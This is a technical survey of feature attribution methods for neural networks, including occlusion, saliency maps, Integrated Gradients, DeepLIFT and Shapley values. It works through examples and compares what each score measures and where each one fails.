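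They showed maps for three images. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the most probable class became "tennis ball", because the dog's ball was still visible. In the second image, a car, the group of units with the strongest response in the fifth layer responded to the writing on the car, but covering the wheel affected the network's output more. A strong internal response to part of an image is therefore poor evidence that the output relies on that part.

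Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network "is highly sensitive to local structure" and does not use only the broad scene. Their three chosen images support this conclusion for those cases but can't show how often it holds. They also recorded probabilities, so missingness bias could explain part of a drop if the grey square raised another class's score.

In a further experiment, Zeiler and Fergus took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of each face, such as the left eye, and checked whether the values in the network's fifth layer rose and fell in the same way for all five dogs. Their measure of disagreement was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, and 0.107 for randomly placed patches. In the seventh layer, the difference between face parts and random patches almost disappeared. Covering parts of images can therefore also show whether a network treats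 corresponding parts of different images alike, although five dogs are a small sample.

### Who cited the earlier work

The two methods use the same mathematics as the older scores. For a grey-scale image, Simonyan and colleagues' map consists of the absolute gradients that Steppe averaged over examples and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus's method differs from Nord and Jacobsson's, which sets inputs to zero, mainly in using a different baseline and removing many features at once.

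| Work | Earlier work it cites for its method | 1990s work on which inputs a network uses |
|---|---|---|
| Baehrens and colleagues | Sensitivity analysis in statistics and expert systems; Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko | A textbook and a chapter, cited for input pruning |
| Simonyan and colleagues | Baehrens and colleagues | None |
| Zeiler and Fergus, for the grey square | None | None |

Baehrens and colleagues say that neural network researchers had taken "solely an ensemble view", citing Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook and a 1998 chapter by Yann LeCun and others. Baxt's work shows that this claim was too broad. Baehrens and colleagues also cite a 2002 method by Féraud and Clérot, which varies one input at a time, much as Lek's profile method does. Klaus-Robert Müller worked on both the 1998 chapter and the 2009 paper. Baehrens and colleagues therefore knew of some of the older research,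 but they mention it for contrast and do not build on it.

Simonyan and colleagues note that Baehrens and colleagues had previously applied "a similar technique", but they don't say that they took the idea from there. They are more explicit about the origin of another method in the same paper, which generates an image that maximises a class score. For this they applied a 2009 technique by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues to a new kind of network. The image method that Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2017 also has a documented source, the method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko.

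Zeiler and Fergus most likely reinvented the idea behind the grey square independently. They call their experiment "a sensitivity analysis", but the term is common throughout science and they cite no source for it. The lack of a citation doesn't prove that they worked independently, since researchers also pick up ideas in conversation. But the idea could have come from common sense alone, as could Lawrence's suggestion on the R mailing list.

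The name "saliency map" is also older than the 2013 method. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) proposed the maps as a way to understand the nonlinearities in feedforward networks with far more inputs than training examples, and applied them to PET scans, which are images of activity in the body. Two of them, Hansen and Lautrup, later worked on Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, where "saliency" is the score used to rank weights for deletion, so the 1995 name may well come from pruning. Simonyan and colleagues do not cite Mørch and colleagues, and vision researchers had long used "saliency map" for a map of what attracts the eye, so the shared name is not evidence that the 2013 method descends from the 1995 one either.

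Later reviews connected the two literatures. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, state that sensitivity analysis had been regularly used in scientific applications such as medical diagnosis and ecological modelling, and "more recently" to explain image classification. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) cites both Zurada and colleagues' 1994 article on sensitivity analysis and Zeiler and Fergus. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) traces the technique to 1960s work on how disturbing a learning system's weights or inputs causes misclassifications.

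These accounts show that later authors recognised the same technique in both periods, but they aren't evidence of what anyone had read in 2013. Not everyone drew the connection. Robnik-Šikonja (2018) put gradient maps of images in a separate family of methods, which depend on a model's internal workings, and left them out of his discussion.

### What would change the output, and what produced it

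Montavon and colleagues object that a gradient does not explain the output itself. For a network that detects cars, they argue, the gradient shows what makes an image more or less a car, not what makes it a car. In their version of the method, each feature's score is its squared gradient, so the scores add up to the squared length of the whole gradient. In the three-feature network at (1, 1, 1), the gradients are 2, 1 and 2, so the scores are 4, 1 and 4. Their sum is 9, which measures how steep the function is at that point, whereas the output is 3.

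*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same objection using a photograph of a rooster. A gradient map marks the pixels to change to make the image look more or less like a rooster to the network. These may include the pixels of a flower in front of the bird, because changing them could restore the part that the flower hides, even though the flower did not lead the network to classify the image as a rooster.

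The objection correctly describes what the map measures, but how much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Baehrens and colleagues developed their method partly for drug discovery, where chemists modify a promising compound to improve it. A chemist who wants to know which modification would make the compound safer needs to know what would change the output. The objection also applies, less strongly, to removal scores, since they too describe the effect of a change. A removal score comes closer to measuring what a feature contributed because the change is large enough to remove the feature, provided that the baseline represents its absence.

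Montavon and colleagues prefer scores that add up to the output. Gradient times input has this property in networks that use max(0, ·) and have no biases. If the bias of −1 in the three-feature network were zero, the products at (1, 1, 1) would be 2, 1 and 2, which add up to the output of 5. With the bias, the products are the same but the output is 3.

Their other criticism is that gradient-based scores are unstable. The value of max(x1, x2) changes continuously, but at (1.01, 1) its gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, while at (1, 1.01) these are reversed. When Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten digit slowly across an image, the network's output changed relatively little but the gradient-based scores fluctuated strongly. SmoothGrad, a later method, reduces these fluctuations by averaging the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. The jumps accurately reflect the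 function, which responds to different features at the two points, but they mean that a map can change completely between two images that look identical to a person.

### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worried that people accepted saliency maps because they looked plausible. An edge detector, which needs no network, produces pictures that closely resemble some of these maps. To test whether maps depend on what a network has learned, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. A map that stays the same after all the weights have been randomized cannot help explain what the network had learned.

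Plain gradient maps changed, so the method passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. It alters the gradient calculation by discarding negative values as they pass back through each hidden unit. For example, if the output of the three-feature network were h1 − 2·h2, the gradient for x3 at (1, 1, 1) would be −2, but guided backpropagation would give 0. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and others, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions. The results therefore show a flaw in particular methods, but not in the plain gradient map that Simonyan and colleagues proposed.

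Gradient times input maps still showed the bird in the original photograph after several layers had been randomised. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost at once when they included them. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. If a picture shows a white digit on a black background, and black is coded as zero, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Removal scores with a baseline of zero have the same property, so the methods of the 1990s would also have produced digit-shaped maps from an untrained network.

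In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. This result is harder to interpret than that of the first test. A network that memorises digits on a blank background can only tell them apart by their ink, so a correct map might also highlight the digit.

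*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a related objection to randomising weights, which is that the result depends on the images used. If an image contains one object on an empty background, maps of very different networks may all highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

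This weakens the case against guided backpropagation but doesn't remove it. The method can respond to training when the images make the difference visible, but Adebayo and colleagues found no response on ordinary photographs, the kind of image people use it on. The two papers agree about plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to randomised weights. It reports that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised, and suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Some of the drop in correlation may therefore come from noise in the randomised network's map.

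The test is still in use. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes it among the ways to evaluate explanations, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image classifier. After randomisation the maps bore little resemblance to the originals, and the paper took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That does not follow, because reversing every map, so that the least important pixel came first, would leave the rank correlations between them unchanged, and the reversed maps would pass too. The test has shown that plain gradient maps depend on the network's weights, but checking whether they rank the pixels correctly requires a case in which the right ranking is known.

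## Attribution methods that combine gradients with removal

The small network with hidden units h1 and h2 returns 3 for the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 when every feature is zero. Its removal scores add up to 4, and its gradient-times-input scores add up to 5. In 2017, two groups published methods that use gradients, or something close to them, to divide the actual difference of 3 among the features. Their scores must satisfy

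sum of the scores = f(x) − f(b)

where b is a baseline input in which every feature has its "absent" value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this requirement completeness. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call it summation-to-delta.

The requirement matters most when people use the output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer may want to know how an extra 300 dollars breaks down. But more than one breakdown can meet the requirement. In the small network, (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both add up to 3, so each method needs a further rule for dividing the difference.

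### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues move all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and average each feature's gradient along the way. The score, called Integrated Gradients, is

IGi = (xi − bi) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi at the point b + t·(x − b) dt, for t from 0 to 1

In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line give a good approximation, and each point requires one gradient calculation.

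With a baseline of zero, the line for the small network runs through the points (t, t, t). The sum entering h1 is 2t − t = t, so h1 is active along the whole line. The sum entering h2 is 2t − 1, so h2 is active only in the second half.

| Part of the line | Gradient for x1 | Gradient for x2 | Gradient for x3 | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| t from 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
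| Average gradient, total rise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Every feature's value is 1, so the scores are 2, 0 and 1. They add up to 3 because, at each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's distance from its baseline.

The removal score also equals the feature's value times an average gradient, but the average is over a line on which only that feature changes. For x1 that average is 1, because h1 shuts off halfway along it. Integrated Gradients uses a line on which x2 shrinks along with x1, so h1 never shuts off and the average is 2.

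Sundararajan and colleagues used the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) to argue against gradients. Integrated Gradients also corrects the error that gradient times input makes on this function at x = 2. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives 2 · 0.5 = 1, the same as the removal score.

However, a score of zero is not evidence that the network ignores a feature. The network responds to x2 at every point on the line, but the negative and positive responses cancel. A nonzero score does show that the feature affects the output somewhere, because otherwise its gradient would be zero everywhere.

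### Do the requirements single out one method?

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to justify their method by its mathematical properties because they distrusted experiments. They argued that a strange test result could be caused by the altered inputs, the network or the attribution method, and they could find no test that distinguished these causes. Besides completeness, they required that a feature with no effect on the function score zero and that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. They also required that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions be the same weighted sum of the two functions' scores.

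Many routes from the baseline to the input satisfy all of these. Moving one feature at a time gives the same scores as removing features in sequence, such as the 1, 2 and 0 found earlier. To choose among routes, Sundararajan and colleagues added symmetry, which requires two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines to score the same. They concluded that the straight line is the only single route that always satisfies symmetry.

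Later papers weakened this conclusion. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states the underlying theorem for weighted averages of several routes, which can also be symmetric. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that Lerma and Lucas had pointed out other, less simple single routes that satisfy every requirement. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a different route. A method that does this may lose symmetry but keeps the other properties. The choice of route is therefore an assumption, like the choice of baseline.

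*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that integrated gradients needs the network's gradients to exist along the path from baseline to input, which ReLU networks do not guarantee. For example, on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), neither partial derivative of max(x1, x2) exists. Software still returns numbers there, but they depend on how its programmers chose to handle ties.

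### DeepLIFT's difference from a reference

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids averaging over many points. It runs the network once on the input and once on a baseline, which they call the reference, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. A single backward pass then works like an ordinary gradient calculation, except that it replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio

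(h − h at the reference) / (z − z at the reference)

where z is the sum entering the unit and h is the unit's value. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule.

In the small network, the sum entering h1 rises from 0 to 1 and so does h1, which gives a ratio of 1. The sum entering h2 rises from −1 to 1 while h2 rises from 0 to 1, which gives a ratio of ½. Multiplying the weights and ratios along each path to the output gives

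x1: 2 · 1 · 1 = 2

x2: −1 · 1 · 1 + 1 · ½ · 2 = 0

x3: 1 · ½ · 2 = 1

These scores are the same as those from Integrated Gradients. They match because, in a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the ratio is exactly the average slope of the unit's activation function. In deeper networks the two methods can differ, because a product of averages does not always equal the average of the products.

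DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients avoid a jump that affects gradient times input. At x = 10.01, the function max(0, x − 10) returns 0.01, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.01. Just below x = 10, that score is zero. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and removal all give x a score of 0.01 at x = 10.01.

DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network computes its function. The following two expressions are equal for all inputs:

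max(0, x1 − 1 − max(0, x2))

max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

Both expressions return 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first expression and 2 and −1 for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. If reliance is a property of the function, as this definition implies, at least one of the two DeepLIFT results depends partly on how the function is implemented.

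Shrikumar and colleagues also objected that the Rescale rule, applied to min(x1, x2), gives all the credit to the smaller input, although the output depends on both. Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative contributions to each unit's sum and averages the effect of adding each one first and adding it second. In h1, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1. Adding the 2 raises h1 by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so x1 gets 1.5. Adding the −1 changes h1 by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, so x2 gets −0.5. In h2, x2 and x3 push in the same direction and share the rise equally. The final scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.

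They tested the rules on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. For each method, they erased up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Erasing the pixels selected by RevealCancel shifted the network's output towards the new digit more than erasing those selected by the other backward-pass methods. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that flat regions caused few problems on these images. In a second test, the network had to detect whether two patterns were both present in artificial DNA sequences. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive credit, and using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this. RevealCancel is designed to share credit between jointly necessary inputs, so the second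 test favours it.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to a problem in game theory also averages over orders, but it uses all of them. Several players earn a joint payoff, and the Shapley value of each is the amount that player adds on joining, averaged over every order in which they could join. To apply this to a network, let v(S) be the output with the features in a set S at their real values and the others at the baseline. For d features, the score of feature i is

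φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The method needs no gradients.

The small network's three features can be switched on in six possible orders. Each row of the table starts from (0, 0, 0) and shows the change in output as each feature switches to 1.

| Order | x1 | x2 | x3 |
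|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 3, so the averages do too. These averages match RevealCancel here, but this does not hold for deep networks in general, because combining Shapley values layer by layer does not give the Shapley values of the whole network.

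The removal score is one of the comparisons in this average. When a feature comes last, all the others already have their real values, so the change in output is its removal score. In the table, x1 comes last in two of the six orderings and adds 1 each time, so its removal score has a weight of one third. With d features, the weight is 1/d. With 20 features, the removal score is one of 524,288 comparisons for each feature and has a weight of one twentieth. The other comparisons measure the feature's effect when some or all of the others are absent, which a single removal cannot measure.

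Sundararajan and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, because x1 is smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½. The researchers called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Removing one feature at a time gives both features 1, because setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

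They also objected that Shapley values require running the network on mixtures of the input and the baseline, which may not resemble anything in the training data. This is a fair concern for photographs, because a mixture is a patchwork, while a point on the straight line between a black baseline and the input is a dimmer version of the same picture. But for blood tests, a patient with every value at half its real level may be no more plausible than one with a few values missing.

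Calculating exact Shapley values for d features takes 2^d network evaluations, which is the main obstacle to using them. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, proposed an approximation that needs about d² evaluations. It estimates a feature's average effect for each possible number of other features present, by passing means and variances through the layers instead of individual inputs. They tested it on a network that rated the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, where an exact calculation took 262,144 evaluations per patient. The approximation came closer to the exact values than single-feature removal, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT did. For 784-pixel digit images, they had no exact values, so they compared the approximation with estimates from random sampling, which took six million evaluations for 50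 images.

### Four answers for the same input

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | The drop in output when this feature alone goes to zero |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | The drop that the slope at the input predicts |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | The feature's share of the rise when all features grow from zero together |
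| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | What the feature adds on average when features switch on one at a time |

The methods disagree about which feature comes first and whether x2 has a score at all, even though the calculations contain no errors or noise. The removal score of 2 is the correct measure of what happens if x3 alone goes to zero, and the Shapley value of 1 is wrong for this. But the removal scores add up to 4, so they can't be used to divide the output of 3 among the features.

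When the function is linear and the baseline is zero, all four methods give each feature a score equal to its coefficient times its value. The scores add up to f(x) − c, where c is the function's constant offset. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two investments of $100,000 and $1,000, whose future value is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Every method gives the first a score of $105,000 and the second a score of $10,000. The plain gradients, 1.05 and 10, rank the second higher, which is the right ranking for deciding where to put the next dollar.

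Removal, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also agree under a weaker condition, which is that the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, such as x1² + x2. Each feature's effect then doesn't depend on the others. At x1 = 3, all three methods give x1 a score of 9. Gradient times input gives 18, because the slope at 3 is steeper than the average slope between 0 and 3. Disagreement among the first three methods is therefore a sign that features interact, while gradient times input can also be wrong when the function curves along a single feature.

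### How closely the methods agreed on trained networks

The 2017 paper by Ancona and colleagues was an early systematic comparison of these methods with single-feature removal. It also covered ε-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. ε-LRP adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero.

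They proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both gradient calculations with a modified slope at each activation function. For ε-LRP, the modified slope is h/z, the unit's value divided by the sum entering it. When every activation function is max(0, ·), h/z equals the ordinary slope, so ε-LRP is the same as gradient times input. When a network has no biases and its activation functions pass through the origin, ε-LRP matches DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero. For example, if the bias of −1 in the small network were zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would all give (2, 1, 2), but removal would still give (1, 1, 2).

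Ancona and colleagues then asked how well the scores predict the effect of removing several features at once. A method satisfies their property "sensitivity-n" if, for every group of n features, its scores add up to the change in output when all n features are set to zero. Removal satisfies it for n = 1 by definition, and Integrated Gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features. They proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy it for every n unless the network behaves linearly, and the small network shows the failure for pairs of features.

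| Pair set to zero | Actual change | Removal | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 and x3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Since exact agreement was impossible, they measured the correlation between the summed scores and the actual changes. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of each size, from one feature to about 80% of the features, and they averaged the results over about a thousand inputs from each data set. The data sets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR10), ImageNet photographs and film reviews (IMDB). The networks ranged from simple ones to Inception V3, a large image classifier.

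Removal predicted best for the smallest groups of features, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely with each other, except in a film-review network that multiplies units together, where DeepLIFT loses completeness. In one digit network, gradient times input came closer to removal than the other gradient methods did. All the methods agreed at nearly every group size in a shallow film-review network, which behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, the gradient methods often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong.

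In one image of a zero, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty centre, while removal did not. Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero one after another, following each method's ranking. The top pixels from removal changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients did better. Each central pixel may have mattered little alone, even though the centre as a whole mattered.

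The test sets groups of features to zero, which favors methods that also represent an absent feature as zero. The resulting inputs are often unnatural, so a method can correlate highly by predicting the network's response to them, even if its scores don't describe how the network handles real inputs.

Ancona and colleagues calculate the effect of removing a single feature as f(x) minus f(x with that feature set to zero). Nord and Jacobsson made the same calculation in 1998, but Ancona and colleagues credit it to Zeiler and Fergus. Neither their paper nor the DeepLIFT paper cites any of the 1990s studies of which inputs a network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues trace their mathematics to economics, where Aumann and Shapley used the same integral in 1974 and later writers used it to share the cost of a project. The clearest link to earlier removal methods is Igor Kononenko, who worked on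 the 2008 method with Robnik-Šikonja and then, with Erik Štrumbelj in 2010, applied Shapley values to individual predictions.

### Impossibility results

Scores that add up correctly can still mislead someone who wants to know how the network would respond to a change. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. The result covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values.

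A case with one feature shows why. Compare these two functions at x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x

Both f and g go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. Anyone who sees only the score must guess the same way for both functions. If they guess "rises" with probability p, they are right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so on average the guess is no better than a coin toss. Adding the same function of other features to both f and g does not help, because their Integrated Gradients or Shapley scores stay equal.

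The argument assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that match at the baseline and the input but differ near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. The argument also assumes that the question concerns behaviour near the input. If the question is instead what happens when x goes to 0, the score is exactly right for both f and g.

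The theorem is also a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee but doesn't measure how often the scores mislead people about ordinarily trained networks, which may rarely look like g. The theorem doesn't cover removal scores, because they are not complete in general, but the example still applies to them, because removal also gives 1 for both functions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* considers tasks such as describing local behaviour, finding features that a model uses wrongly, and advising people how to change a decision. It recommends defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly on inputs changed to suit that task, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. This procedure needs no gradients, and the changes need not be removals.

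In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of collinear features, meaning features that vary closely together, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They argue that ranking a collinear pair amounts to tossing a coin, and propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. This may give a steadier ranking, but it describes the ensemble rather than the single model whose reliance on its features is in question.

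### Attempts at a common framework in 2026

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort attribution methods by five choices: what the output means when features are absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, how inputs are altered, and the rule for passing a quantity back through the network. They report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They mainly argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

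The four-way calculation supports that claim, since the scores differ even with the same baseline throughout. But Sarpong and Commey overstate the result of Bilodeau and colleagues when they describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The theorem concerns what one can infer from complete and linear scores. It does not explain why Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which are both complete and linear, differ. They differ because they take different paths from the baseline to the input.

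The preprint *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines the groups of present features used in Shapley values with the gradient averaging used in Integrated Gradients. According to one of its theorems, any linear and continuous score for a feature has a unique representation as a weighted integral. Several methods can therefore be written in the same notation, but their scores can still differ because each method keeps its own weights.

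The combined method also loses a property of both its sources, that the scores add up to the correct total. By Fanale's derivation, an interaction among d features receives only 1/d of its true value in functions built from products of features. For x1 · x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each feature ½, for the correct total of 1. By Fanale's formula, the combined scores add up to only ½. Fanale acknowledges this shortfall and treats the exact formula for it as an advantage. Whether the combined method is more useful than its sources is an empirical question, and the preprint offers only preliminary tests on 1,187 images of breast tissue.

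*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move from the output towards the inputs, one favouring positive contributions and the other negative ones. For ReLU networks, its theorems derive the ordinary gradient and a family of LRP rules from the players' best strategies. The paper distinguishes this game, whose players choose routes through the network's internal units, from the one behind Shapley values, whose players are the features. The theorems therefore connect gradients with LRP but not with removal.

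The paper also derives new attribution rules by changing the players' strategies. It reports that, on a vision transformer, one of these rules located objects in images better than every method it was compared with. Like the object-location contest that Simonyan and colleagues entered, this gives only indirect evidence about what the network relies on. A more relevant finding is that comparing the players' routes can distinguish a trained network from one with randomised weights even when their attribution maps look alike.

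## Redundant and interacting inputs

A removal score near zero invites an argument in four steps:

1. The analyst removed the feature.
2. Nothing else changed.
3. The output barely moved.
4. Therefore, the network does not rely on the feature.

Removing inputs one at a time and computing gradients can both miss inputs whose contribution has saturated. Shrikumar and colleagues showed this with a small network that computes f = min(1, x1 + x2), which adds two inputs and caps the total at 1. The network has a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and outputs 1 − h. At (1, 1) the output is 1. It stays at 1 if either input is set to zero, but falls to 0 if both are. The gradients at (1, 1) are also zero, because the total of 2 is well above the cap and a very small change in either input doesn't affect the output.

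The function does rely on x1, since setting x1 to zero at (1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0. At (1, 1), setting x1 to zero leaves the output at 1 because x2 supplies the same information. Holding the other inputs fixed kept x2 at a value that was enough for the full output on its own. The third premise concerns only one example and one baseline. The argument also needs the premise that a feature's effect is the same whatever values the other features have. This holds when the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, but trained networks rarely have this form.

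Testing more examples may not help. Suppose half of a data set is (0, 0) and the other half is (1, 1). With a baseline of zero, both features score zero on every example, even though the output switches between 0 and 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the average of each feature, x1 gets a nonzero score at (0, 0), because raising it to 0.5 raises the output to 0.5.

Raskutti and colleagues found flat regions like this in a trained network that recognises handwritten digits. They explained its answers for ten images of a zero, five with the highest predicted probability of being a zero and five with the lowest. When the network was confident and correct, the gradients were close to zero, and so was gradient times input. They attribute this to saturation in the final layer. Integrated Gradients did not have this problem.

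### When removing both inputs changes nothing

Exclusive-or, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, has the opposite problem. At (1, 1) it returns 0. Removing either input raises the output to 1, so each input's removal score is −1. Removing both gives (0, 0), where the output is again 0, so the joint removal doesn't show that the function relies on the inputs, although the single removals do.

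Double negatives behave in much the same way. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a language model's classification of the sentence from positive to negative. Removing "fails" as well would remove the resulting criticism.

The two functions differ in how the single scores relate to the joint one:

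effect of removing both = score of x1 + score of x2 − I

I = f(x) − f(x without x1) − f(x without x2) + f(x without both)

The quantity I measures the interaction between the two inputs. For the capped sum, I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the joint effect is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. For exclusive-or, I = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and the joint effect is −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. Single removals are not enough to compute I, because its last term requires a run with both inputs removed.

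A negative I does not reliably indicate redundancy. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found negative interactions between different parts of the dog and interpreted them as redundancy. That is plausible, because half of the dog is usually enough to recognise it. But the exclusive-or of two independent coin flips has an even more negative interaction at (1, 1), although the flips carry no information about each other.

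Shapley values give each input ½ for the capped sum, detecting a dependence that removal misses, but they give each input 0 for exclusive-or at (1, 1). These values must be 0 because the output there is the same as at the baseline and the two inputs play identical roles. Computing both kinds of score therefore reveals dependences that either one alone would miss.

### Inputs that duplicate each other

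In the capped sum, an input is redundant because of how the function uses it. An input can also be redundant because of the data, for instance when it always has the same value as another input. In *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis*, Takenaga, Abe and colleagues (1990) considered an input redundant if other inputs "expressed" it, as in this second case, or if it did not contribute to recognition. They expected the network's outputs to be hardly sensitive to such inputs, which would therefore have small scores.

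This does not follow when inputs are duplicated. Suppose x1 and x2 are always both 0 or both 1, and the correct output is their shared value. The following functions all fit these data perfectly.

| Function | Score of x1 at (1, 1) | Score of x2 at (1, 1) | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½·x1 + ½·x2 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(x1, x2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

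Both single-removal scores are small only for the capped sum. All five functions fit the data equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its starting weights and the training procedure. The data determine only the joint score, because they include (1, 1) and (0, 0). The three scores together distinguish all five functions, so removing duplicated inputs one at a time is still useful, as long as the pair is also removed together.

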